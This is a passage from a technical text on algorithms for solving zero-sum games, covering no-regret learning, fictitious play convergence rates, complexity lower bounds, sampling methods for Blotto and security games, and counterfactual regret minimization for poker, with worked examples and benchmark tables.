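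A no-regret learning rule is one whose average regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponent does. The best known is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. It gives every pure strategy a weight, initially 1, and plays each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the attacker multiplies the weight of every attack by e^(ηu), where u is that attack's expected payoff against the defender's current mixed strategy. The defender multiplies the weight of each post by e^(−ηu), where u is now the expected loss. The step size η sets how fast the players react. In the three-target game with η = 0.1, the first rounds are:

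| Round | Attack probabilities for A, B, C | Guard probabilities for A, B, C | Exploitability of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.371, 0.325, 0.304 | 0.352, 0.329, 0.319 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.407, 0.316, 0.277 | 0.378, 0.322, 0.300 | 1.66 |

The attacker first moves toward A, away from the equilibrium probability of 2/9, because A is the most profitable target when the guard covers all targets equally. The guard then moves toward A too, and B and C become more attractive only after the guard has spent enough time at A.

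Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. It tracks the regret for not having played each pure strategy and plays each strategy that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. Against a uniform defender, attacks on A, B and C earn 4, 8/3 and 2, and a uniform attacker earns 26/9. The regrets are then 10/9, −2/9 and −8/9, so the attacker always chooses A in round 2. The same calculation leads the defender to guard A, so the attacker earns nothing, while B would have earned 4 and C would have earned 3. The regrets become 10/9, 34/9 and 19/9, and in round 3 the attacker chooses A, B and C with probabilities 16%, 54% and 30%.

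Regret matching needs no step size, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant does not change the strategies it chooses. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) cites these two properties as part of the method's appeal.

### Why low regret leads to an equilibrium

Suppose the players use mixed strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T over T rounds, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Let E be the attacker's total expected payoff, which is also the defender's total loss.

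The best fixed attack would have earned its payoff against each y_t in turn, and those payoffs add up to T times its payoff against ȳ. The attacker's regret is therefore

T × max_i (Aȳ)_i − E.

In the same way, the defender's regret is

E − T × min_j (x̄ᵀA)_j.

When we add the two regrets, E cancels, and the sum equals T times the exploitability of the average strategies. If both average regrets tend to zero, so does the exploitability. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, traces this argument to a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

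The identity holds for any sequence of play, including the six rounds of fictitious play in the table above. The attacker earned 11 in total and would have earned 18 with the best fixed attack, so the attacker's regret is 7. The defender lost 11 and would have lost 9 by always guarding B, so the defender's regret is 2. The two regrets sum to 9, which is 6 rounds times an exploitability of 1.5.

The argument applies to the average strategies but not to those of the last round, which may keep circling the equilibrium. A program therefore usually stores the averages as well as the weights. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) notes that the last-round strategies of regret matching+, a popular variant that resets negative regrets to zero, can fail to converge even in a 3 × 3 game. It proves that those of another variant, which adjusts its effective step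 size to the length of its regret vector, converge in every zero-sum matrix game. This variant's error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of rounds.

That factor depends on the game. For a version with one payoff evaluation per round, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) derives a formula for the factor and finds that the formula matches the observed speed in 240 random games. At best, the error is multiplied by 1/√2 each round, which adds a decimal digit of accuracy about every seven rounds.

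### How many rounds multiplicative weights needs

A short proof bounds the regret of multiplicative weights. Suppose the attacker has N pure strategies and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The weights initially sum to N. After T rounds, their sum is at least the weight of the best attack, e^(ηG), where G is the total payoff that attack would have earned.

The sum cannot have grown much faster than the attacker's earnings. In each round it grows by the average of e^(ηu) over the attacker's mixed strategy, and an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that this average is at most e^(ηp + η²/8), where p is the attacker's expected payoff in that round. Over T rounds, this gives e^(ηG) ≤ N × e^(ηE + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging leads to

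regret = G − E ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when a player reacts too slowly, and the second when a player reacts too fast. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound is √(T ln N / 2). If both players have N strategies, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most √(2 ln N / T), so T = 2 ln N / ε² rounds guarantee an exploitability of at most ε.

For N = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is about 22,000 rounds. For the 10,015,005 pure strategies of the Blotto game with 20 troops and 10 battlefields, it rises only to about 322,000. Payoffs in that game range from −8 to 8, so an error of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.16 of a battlefield.

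As the number of strategies grows, the computation per round grows much faster than the number of rounds. A mixed strategy can give every pure strategy positive probability, so a round takes two matrix-vector products, one for each player's payoffs. When both sides have the same number of troops, the game is symmetric and one product is enough for both players. At the 28 hours per product estimated earlier for the Blotto game, 322,000 products would take about a thousand years. A program can avoid this if it can compute the probabilities without listing the strategies (see the next section).

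The usual bound for regret matching grows with √N, so it is weaker than the bound for multiplicative weights, which grows with √(ln N). In practice, regret matching often does better than this comparison suggests. The 2025 variant narrows the gap between theory and practice by reaching an exploitability proportional to 1/T while remaining parameter-free.

### Reading one row and one column

With sampling, a round of multiplicative weights can take as little computation as a round of fictitious play. The program draws one pure strategy for each player from their current mixed strategies, and each player updates their weights as if the opponent had played only the drawn strategy. This requires one column of the payoff matrix for the attacker and one row for the defender. In round 1 of the three-target game, if the draw puts the guard at C, the attacker's estimated payoffs are 6, 4 and 0, instead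 of the exact 4, 8/3 and 2. The estimates are correct on average, so their errors tend to cancel out over many rounds.

Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan analyzed a method of this kind in the 1990s. *Coordinate Methods for Matrix Games* (2020) gives its running time as proportional to r × log²(mn) / ε², where r is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. For a large enough matrix and a moderate ε, this is less than the number of entries, so the program finds an approximate equilibrium without reading most of the matrix. *Sublinear classical and quantum algorithms for general matrix games* (2020) cites a quantum algorithm that would need about (√m + √n) / ε³ steps, though the factor 1/ε³ is a million at ε = 0.01.

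Sampling noise makes high accuracy slow to reach. The method in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Games* (2019) occasionally computes exact products at a reference point, and in between samples only the difference between the current strategies and that point. The noise shrinks as the strategies approach the reference point. The method's running time is proportional to K + √(K(m + n)) / ε, up to logarithms, where K is the number of nonzero entries in the matrix. In the game with 3 guards and 3 attacks on 40 targets, which has 9,880 strategies per player, the formula gives about 240 million operations at ε = 0.01, between two and three times the number of entries in the matrix.

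### How slow fictitious play can be

Fictitious play also reads only one row and one column per round, but its proven convergence rate is much slower than that of multiplicative weights. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in every zero-sum game. Her proof implies that for an m × n game, the exploitability after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For a 10 × 10 game, the exponent is −1/18, so guaranteeing each extra digit of accuracy with this bound takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds.

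In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate for fictitious play is t^(−1/2), as it is for typical no-regret learning. An extra digit of accuracy would then take only 100 times as many rounds. Rock-paper-scissors shows where the square root comes from. The two players always match each other's choice, and they switch strategies after runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. The highest cumulative payoff of any strategy grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the number of rounds grows with the square of that number. After 9, 36, 81 and so on rounds, the exploitability is exactly 4/(3√t).

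*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gave the first counterexample, using the game in which the row player earns 1 if both players pick the same one of n numbers and 0 otherwise. It constructs a run whose exploitability shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/n). For n = 3, the players first make several totals equal and then replay a slow run of the two-number game on the first two numbers. After the replay, one player's three totals are equal again, so the process can repeat on a larger scale. A run for n numbers contains runs for n − 1 numbers in the same way.

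This construction works only because many choices tie and the tie-breaking rule always picks the option that slows convergence most. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that breaking ties in a fixed order restores the rate t^(−1/2) in this game, and in every game whose payoff matrix has positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their proof does not cover the three-target game, which has zeros on the diagonal. They thought the conjecture was likely to hold in general if ties were broken in a fixed order.

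Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, ruled this out with a 10 × 10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the exploitability still shrinks only as fast as t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and both players use the tenth only in round 1, to set the starting payoff totals. Both players stay in one copy for a long phase, then move to the next. The payoffs between copies undo the relative progress of earlier phases, so each phase runs as if fictitious play had just restarted in that copy. Phase k lasts about 108k² rounds. After k phases, the number of rounds played grows like k³ and the highest payoff total like k², so the exploitability is proportional to 1/k, and therefore to t^(−1/3).

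Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to a family of games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the exploitability shrinks like t^(−1/k). To build the next game, they keep the old matrix as a block and add 2k + 3 strategies. One of these ends each long pass through the old game, and the others reset the totals so that a new pass can start. They checked the construction in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

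| Strategies per player | Exploitability after t rounds | Factor in rounds for one more digit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100,000,000 |

No single power of t therefore bounds the exploitability in all games. It remains open whether fictitious play on an n × n game can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows when ties follow a fixed order, since the exponents in the new family shrink only like 1/√n. However, all these games are carefully constructed, and Daskalakis and Pan's simulations on random games suggested a rate of t^(−1/2). Fictitious play is therefore reasonable to try if the program monitors the exploitability, but it has no useful guarantee in advance.

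A better choice of step size can speed up fictitious play, which moves the average strategies a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way toward the latest best responses. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the fraction that lowers the exploitability most. This requires no further matrix entries, because the payoffs for any fraction are weighted averages of payoffs the program already has.

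The method can get stuck, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. After the first step, from all Rock to 1/3 Rock and 2/3 Paper, the best responses are tied. If the program picks Paper again, the best fraction is zero and the method stops there. In their run it escaped only because rounding errors made the steps slightly too long. They therefore impose a small minimum step, which gives an exploitability proportional to 1/T, with a constant that depends on the game. In random n × n games, they observed a rate of about n/T.

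### Optimistic updates and the 1/ε barrier

The term ηT/8 in the regret bound of multiplicative weights allows for payoffs that change unpredictably. But when both players use the algorithm with a small step size, the payoffs change little from one round to the next. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round's payoffs. In the three-target game, this raises the probability of attacking A in round 2 from 0.371 to 0.410.

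The regret then depends on how much the payoffs change between rounds, which depends on how much the opponent's strategy changes. If both players use suitable constant step sizes, each player's regret stays below a bound proportional to log(mn), however many rounds they play. The exploitability of the averages is therefore at most proportional to log(mn)/T, and the number of rounds needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The first-order solver PDLP, from the linear programming section, uses a similar idea in its extrapolation step.

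Two earlier methods also reached 1/ε steps. Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox (2004) takes a trial step, computes the payoffs there and uses them to step from the original point. Yurii Nesterov's method replaces the maximum over attacks with a smooth function that differs from it by at most about ε. According to *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2024), the gradient of this function can change at a rate L of up to about log(n)/ε. An accelerated gradient method then needs roughly √(L/ε) = √(log n)/ε steps.

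For two decades no one improved on 1/ε, and there were reasons to think that no one could. In their 2025 paper, Karmarkar and colleagues list three:

- No learning method that keeps regret low throughout can bring the exploitability of its averages down faster than 1/T.
- Minimizing a general function as smooth as Nesterov's takes about 1/ε gradient evaluations.
- A broader class of problems that includes zero-sum games also takes about 1/ε steps in the worst case.

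None of these results applies to every algorithm that computes an equilibrium of a matrix game. An algorithm may test strategies that would be terrible to play, as long as its final answer is good.

### From 1/ε to ε^(−2/3)

Karmarkar and colleagues used this freedom to reduce the number of products to about ε^(−8/9) in 2025 and ε^(−2/3) in 2026. Both algorithms replace the original game with a sequence of easier ones that penalize players for moving away from their current strategies. They search for a penalty size that keeps the equilibrium of each easier game close to those strategies.

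The solver for the easier games gradually builds an approximation of the payoff matrix and takes long steps that would work if the approximation were accurate. If the next product shows that a step failed, it also reveals a direction in which the approximation was wrong, and the solver corrects the approximation in that direction. Because the payoffs are bounded, the total size of these corrections is limited, and so is the number of failed steps. This approach is called "smooth until proven guilty". The 2026 algorithm also keeps the approximation from one easier game to the next instead of rebuilding it each time.

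Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas 1/ε, ε^(−8/9) and ε^(−2/3) give 10,000, about 3,600 and about 460 products at ε = 0.0001. Karmarkar and colleagues say that the new results do not immediately reduce running time or memory use. Storing an approximation of the matrix can take far more memory than storing m + n numbers, and solving the easier games also takes computation.

Kornowski and Shamir proved that ε^(−2/3) products is the best possible for deterministic algorithms, up to logarithms. For any such algorithm, they construct a matrix piece by piece. Each new piece is consistent with every product computed so far but changes which strategies are best. After T products, the algorithm's answer can still be off by about T^(−3/2). The first version of their paper, in 2024, proved a lower bound of only ε^(−2/5) products for equilibria, and a revision in December 2025 raised it to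 ε^(−2/3).

The proof requires a matrix whose size is at least some power of 1/ε. In a smaller game, an algorithm can read the whole matrix in min(m, n) products by multiplying it by each pure strategy of the player who has fewer. For the game with 40 attacks and 847,660,528 plans, the algorithm can read the matrix in 40 products and then solve the game exactly. Whether randomized algorithms can do better than ε^(−2/3) is an open question.

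Kornowski and Shamir also studied the related problem of finding a plane that separates two sets of points, and showed that an algorithm needs products on both sides of the matrix to solve it in fewer steps. An algorithm that can multiply the matrix from only one side and read single rows needs about 1/γ² steps, where γ is the margin by which the best plane separates the points. With products on both sides, about 1/γ^(2/3) steps are enough.

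### A floor for regret

In November 2026, Tsuchiya settled how low regret can go when the two players have the same number of strategies and learn by deterministic rules. With payoffs between −1 and 1, for any such pair of rules there is a game in which the sum of the two regrets after H rounds is at least

(1/12) × min(H, log₂ min(m, n)).

Optimistic Hedge has regret proportional to log(mn). If m = n, no deterministic method can beat it by more than a constant factor, even if each player can see the opponent's strategies and payoffs. For the Blotto game's 10,015,005 strategies, the lower bound on total regret is 1.9, so the average strategies have an exploitability of at least 1.9/T in the worst game of that size.

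Tsuchiya also builds the matrix while the players learn, adding terms that leave all earlier payoffs unchanged. One row always earns 0, but every strategy the row player has used so far earns −1/3 against one particular column. Each round can rule out up to about half of the remaining candidates for the safe row, so the construction lasts for about log₂ min(m, n) rounds, each adding 1/3 to the total regret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model produced the final version of the construction, which Tsuchiya then revised substantially.

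The players' numbers of strategies matter when one player has many more than the other. If one player has only two strategies, some learning rules keep both players' regrets at 4 or less, however many the other player has.

The same argument shows that an algorithm needs at least log₂(min(m, n))/48 products to bring the exploitability down to 1/6. This is the first lower bound for a fixed accuracy that grows with the size of the game. It is too weak to matter in practice, because it stays below one product until both players have at least 2⁴⁸ strategies.

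### When learning beats a linear program

An interior-point iteration on a dense m × n matrix with m ≤ n takes about m²n + m³/3 multiplications, and a round of multiplicative weights takes 2mn. If the interior-point method needs 40 iterations, multiplicative weights does less arithmetic only if it needs fewer than about 20m rounds when n is much larger than m, or about 27m rounds when the two are equal.

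In the game with 9,880 strategies per player, the break-even point is about 263,000 rounds. By then, multiplicative weights reaches an exploitability of about 0.008, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The table gives the number of multiplications for this game. For the sampled and optimistic methods, it sets the unknown constants to 1, so those figures could easily be too low by a factor of ten.

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
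|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sampled multiplicative weights | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Optimistic Hedge | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Interior-point method, 40 iterations | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ |

Each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the work by 100 for the first two methods and by 10 for the third, but adds just a few iterations to an interior-point method. The linear program also compares better in actual running time than it does in the table. Processors run the dense matrix operations of an interior-point method near top speed, but they spend most of a matrix-vector product waiting for entries to arrive from memory.

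The linear program has a much larger advantage when one player has few strategies. With 40 attacks and 847,660,528 plans, the break-even point is 800 rounds. Multiplicative weights guarantees only ε = 0.16 after 800 rounds and needs about 208,000 for ε = 0.01. Optimistic Hedge reaches about 0.03 in 800 rounds, again with its constant set to 1.

For very large square games, learning takes less work and memory than an interior-point method. For the Blotto game, an interior-point method would need about 10²¹ multiplications per iteration and 802 terabytes to store the system of equations it solves. Multiplicative weights needs about 10¹⁴ multiplications per round, and only 80 megabytes per player if it recomputes the payoffs each time. Even so, multiplicative weights would take a thousand years, while the compact linear program of Behnezhad and colleagues takes 3.6 seconds.

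## Learning without a stored weight for every pure strategy

Multiplicative weights needs few rounds even in very large games. A defender assigning 10 guards to 100 targets has about 17 trillion pure strategies, but about 6,100 rounds guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. However, a program that stored a weight for each pure strategy would need 138 terabytes of memory and would rewrite all of it every round.

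If the game has the right structure, a program can learn without storing a weight for every pure strategy. It can keep one number for each part of a strategy and draw whole strategies from those numbers, or it can call a best-response procedure in each round. In a game tree, it can learn separately at each decision point.

### Weights that factorize

In Colonel Blotto, the total past payoff of a split of troops is a sum over battlefields. Multiplicative weights raises e to a multiple of that sum, so the weight of a split is a product with one factor per battlefield. The program therefore needs to store only one factor for each number of troops on each battlefield.

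As a small example, take a player with 3 troops and 3 battlefields who earns the number of battlefields won minus the number lost. Let the step size be ln 2, so that each point of past payoff doubles a weight. After one round, in which the opponent played (2, 1, 0), the factors are:

| Troops sent | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
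| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The split (0, 2, 1) has weight 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. To turn this into a probability, the program needs the sum of the weights of all ten splits. Write w_h(t) for the factor of sending t troops to battlefield h, and R_h(y) for the total weight of all ways to divide y troops among battlefield h and those after it. Then

R_h(y) = Σ w_h(t) × R_{h+1}(y − t), summed over t from 0 to y.

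For y = 0, 1, 2 and 3, R₃(y) is 1, 2, 2 and 2, and R₂(y) is 1/2, 2, 5 and 9. The normalizing sum is R₁(3) = 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1/2 = 10.

The program can use the same numbers to draw a split one battlefield at a time. The four terms of the last sum show that battlefield 1 gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 troops with probabilities 0.45, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. If it gets none, battlefield 2 gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 troops with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and battlefield 3 gets the rest. The split (0, 2, 1) therefore has probability 0.45 × 4/9 = 0.2, which matches its weight of 2 out of 10.

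This recursion is the dynamic program for best responses from the previous sections, with a sum in place of a minimum. With 20 troops and 10 battlefields, it takes about 2,300 multiplications. The 322,000 rounds that guarantee an error of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale take about two billion operations for both players. That is a few seconds of computation, instead of the thousand years estimated earlier. Random draws add noise, which raises the number of rounds by a small constant factor. The program can avoid this noise by also running the recursion from the other end, which gives the exact probability of every number of troops on every battlefield.

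Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) bounded the total running time of this approach in *Sampling Equilibria*. With n troops, k battlefields and payoffs of at most 1, the approach needs about k log(n)/ε² rounds. A fast Fourier transform computes the sums for each round in about nk steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The total is therefore about nk²/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. They recommend this version when n is at most of order k².

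For much larger armies, the program approximates the sums. R_h(y) never falls as y grows, because extra troops never lower the payoff, so the program can treat it as constant over long stretches and use binary search to find where each one ends. The number of stretches depends on the number of rounds and the accuracy of the approximation, so the running time depends on n only through log n. For a fixed accuracy, it is about k⁴ log⁴ n.

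The running time, however, grows steeply as ε shrinks. The time per round grows with the square of the number of rounds T, so the total grows like T³. Since T is proportional to 1/ε², the full bound is about k⁴ log⁴(n)/ε⁶. If we ignore constants, then for 10 battlefields and ε = 0.1 this method is faster than the exact recursion only above several hundred million troops, which is the size of a budget of several million dollars counted in cents.

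### Sampling guard plans step by step

The same factorization works in a security game, where the weight of a plan is a product of one factor per covered target. When the rules about which targets the guards can cover together are complicated, there may be no simple recursion. Beaglehole and colleagues solve this problem for rules that form a matroid. Under such rules, guards may stay idle, and if one allowed plan covers more targets than another, at least one of the larger plan's targets can always be added to the smaller plan. Rules that let each guard reach only certain targets satisfy this condition. The patrol that covers either A and B or C alone violates it, because neither A nor B can be added to C.

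Computing the normalizing sum exactly is intractable for matroids in general. The program instead starts from any full plan and changes it at random. Suppose two guards protect three targets whose factors are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and the current plan covers A and B. Each step has two parts:

1. Remove a random target from the plan, say A.
2. Add a target that the rules allow, with probability proportional to its factor. Here A returns with probability 4/5, and C replaces it with probability 1/5.

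In the long run, the plans AB, AC and BC appear with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, in proportion to their weights of 8, 4 and 2. For any matroid with k guards, getting close to the right distribution takes about k steps times a logarithmic factor.

Solving the whole game takes about k³ log³(n)/ε⁴ + qk² log²(n)/ε² steps, where n is the number of targets and q is the number of distinct target values. For 10 guards, 100 targets and ε = 0.1, the first term alone is about a billion steps. If the guards are interchangeable, a linear program with 101 variables solves this game exactly. Sampling is therefore useful mainly for very long target lists with few distinct values.

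A random walk that changes one part of a strategy at a time does not always work well. In Blotto, a good split often requires changes on many battlefields at once, and in simulations by Beaglehole and colleagues such a walk converged very slowly even in small games. They also sampled orderings for the ranking duel between search engines, but they consider their bound of about n⁹/ε⁴ for n pages impractical. The compact program with n² marginals is a better choice for that game.

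### Learning from best responses alone

Sampling requires a way to draw from a weighted distribution, and many games have no known way to do this even though they have a fast best-response oracle. Fictitious play needs only best responses, but it is predictable and can be very slow. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to the running totals before choosing the best response.

Suppose a defender with one guard has seen one attack on A and one on B in the three-target game. Guarding A would have saved 6 in total, B 4 and C nothing, so under fictitious play the defender guards A. If the defender first adds a random amount between 0 and 10 to each total, say 1, 7 and 5, the totals become 7, 11 and 5, and the defender guards B instead. The defender's average regret tends to zero because the opponent cannot predict the random amounts.

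Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, credit James Hannan with the idea in 1957 and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala with bringing it into wide use in 2005. The method requires payoffs that are linear in a small number of parts, so that a few random numbers change the totals of all pure strategies at once. The matching duel between dating sites has no compact linear program but meets this condition, and each round requires computing one maximum-weight matching per player.

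*Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to games in which some actions are randomly unavailable, as when bad weather closes part of a patrol area. A pure strategy in such a game must name an action for every set of actions that might be available, and 11 actions can form 2,047 such sets. The paper proves that one weight per action is enough to approximate an equilibrium strategy as closely as desired. For example, if rock, paper and scissors have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and rock is unavailable, the player chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3.

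With high probability, the error after T rounds is at most proportional to √(n log n / T), where n is the number of actions, so the bound does not depend on the number of possible sets. In experiments, the method scaled better than standard game solvers and came close to an equilibrium in large games.

### What best responses cannot do

Best responses help much less when payoffs are not linear. Hazan and Koren consider an N × N game in which an algorithm can ask only for single payoffs or for best responses to any mixed strategy. They assume that each answer takes constant time, which favors the algorithm. Their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in about √N/ε² steps, and they prove that every algorithm needs about √N steps in some games even to get within 1/4 of the value. Without best-response queries, the time would be proportional to N.

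Their algorithm needs far more rounds than multiplicative weights, but each round takes almost no time. For a game with 17 trillion strategies per player, √N is about 4 million, which is manageable. For the all-in poker game in the second section, which has 2¹⁶⁹ pure strategies, √N is about 3 × 10²⁵.

The lower bound also covers fictitious play and the double oracle method of the next section, since both access the game only through payoffs and best responses. The bound is consistent with Xu's theorem that security games are as easy to solve as their best-response problems, because payoffs in those games are linear in the marginals.

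### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a learning method for game trees. It keeps one regret for each action at each decision point. In the all-in poker game, a player has 169 decision points with two actions each, so the program stores 338 regrets and 338 running totals for the average strategy.

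A decision point covers all positions that the player cannot tell apart, such as the same hand and bets against different hidden cards. One iteration has four steps, as Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, set them out:

1. Go through the tree from the start and compute the probability of reaching each position under the current strategies.
2. Go back from the endings and compute the value of each action, weighted by the probability that the opponent and chance allow the position to arise.
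3. Add to each action's regret the difference between its value and the value of the current mixture of actions.
4. Use regret matching to choose the next strategy at every decision point, and add the current one to the running average.

Suppose calling a bet at some decision point would earn 3 and folding would lose 1, and the player does each half the time. The current mixture earns 1, so calling is better by 2 and folding worse by 2. If the opponent's moves and the cards allow play to reach this point with probability 0.2, the regrets for calling and folding change by +0.4 and −0.4.

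The method is called counterfactual because it leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves, so a player who almost never reaches a decision point still learns how to act there. That probability is used only in the average strategy, where each round is weighted by how likely the player was to reach the decision point.

With perfect recall, a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the decision points, as *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains. Low regret at each decision point therefore brings the average strategies close to an equilibrium, and the error after T iterations is at most proportional to 1/√T. The CFR+ variant uses regret matching+ instead of regret matching and usually converges much faster.

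*Revisiting Game Representations* (2021) shows that each iteration visits every position in the tree once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. The program can generate the positions from the rules as it goes instead of storing the tree. According to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019), its memory use grows only with the number of decision points.

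Some game trees contain many copies of the same situation. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends CFR to graphs in which branches can merge. The layered graph for Blotto has this form, so CFR would need only one regret per edge.

### Solving limit hold'em

The largest early success of CFR+ was solving heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Michael Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 with a program called Cepheus. They ran 1,579 iterations over 68 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, using about 900 core-years of computation and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

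According to Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Cepheus cut the tree after the second betting round and assigned the subtrees to separate machines. In each iteration, one machine handled the top of the tree, sent the others the probabilities of reaching their subtrees, and waited for them to send back the values.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the final strategy's exploitability was below one thousandth of a big blind per game. The solution is approximate, but even an opponent who played perfectly against it would win almost nothing on average.

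Kim and Sandholm have since moved CFR to GPUs by rewriting each iteration as a series of sparse matrix operations. Their program ran up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of game algorithms.

Li and Huang pointed out that a GPU spends most of such an iteration starting many tiny tasks. Their program converts the game tree into flat arrays and processes each level in large batches. The order of the remaining tasks never changes, so the program records it once and replays the whole iteration with a single command. It ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program on the same GPU, and most of the gain came from the flat arrays. On eight CPU threads without a GPU, the flat-array version was still 2 to 51 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program on a GPU. On a no-limit hold'em endgame with 83,040 information sets (the situations that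 a player can distinguish), ten thousand iterations take four seconds. The program uses about 570 bytes per position, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes could hold a tree of about 140 million positions.

### Measured against linear programs

Solvers for sequence-form linear programs have to store the payoff matrix, so researchers long considered them impractical for large game trees. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, tested this view on a single processor core. The table shows some of their results, including the fastest of four CFR variants for each game.

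| Game | Sequences of both players | Nonzero payoffs | Simplex | Interior-point | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (a small poker game), 13 cards | 12,014 | 95,056 | 2.4 s | 0.24 s | 1,823 s |
| Battleship on a 4 × 3 board | 639,984 | 82,076 | 81 s | 1.5 s | 4,059 s |
| Sheriff, a game of smuggling and bribes | 1,030,206 | 2,020,151 | 5.2 s | 67 s | 287 s |
| No-limit hold'em endgame | 61,062 | 25,240,149 | 54 s | over 1,800 s | 3,350 s |

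CFR ran until its exploitability fell to 0.0001 in the first three games and 0.0018 in the last, with payoffs scaled so that the largest matrix entry was 1. The simplex method was faster in every game, even though it solved each one to machine precision. A GPU would narrow the gap by speeding up CFR's iterations, but it would not reduce the number of iterations needed for high accuracy.

For the hold'em endgame, Zhang and Sandholm first compressed the payoff matrix, which cut the number of nonzero entries from 25 million to 229,454. A small example shows why poker matrices compress so well. If the players hold hands ranked from 1 to 4, the matrix of wins and losses is almost full:

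| | Hand 1 | Hand 2 | Hand 3 | Hand 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand 1** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Hand 2** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Hand 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Hand 4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In poker, hands of neighboring strength beat almost the same opposing hands. If we subtract each row of the payoff matrix from the next, only two nonzero entries remain per row, however many hands there are. The linear program can store these differences and recover the original payoffs with a few extra variables. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) used this idea to shrink poker matrices by a factor of 200 to 400 in under a second. Zhang and Sandholm's more general method shrank them by a factor of 20 to 50 in the same tests and took minutes to hours.

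Zhang and Sandholm also compared the compressed linear programs with a poker-specific version of CFR, giving both the same total time. The times below include compression, and exploitability is in big blinds.

| Endgame | Method | Time | Memory | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last card | Simplex, full matrix | 2,904 s | 5,569 MB | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| After the last card | Simplex, compressed | 509 s | 259 MB | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
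| After the last card | Poker-specific CFR | 509 s | 572 MB | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One card to come | Interior-point, compressed | 726 s | 1,545 MB | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One card to come | Poker-specific CFR | 726 s | 133 MB | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

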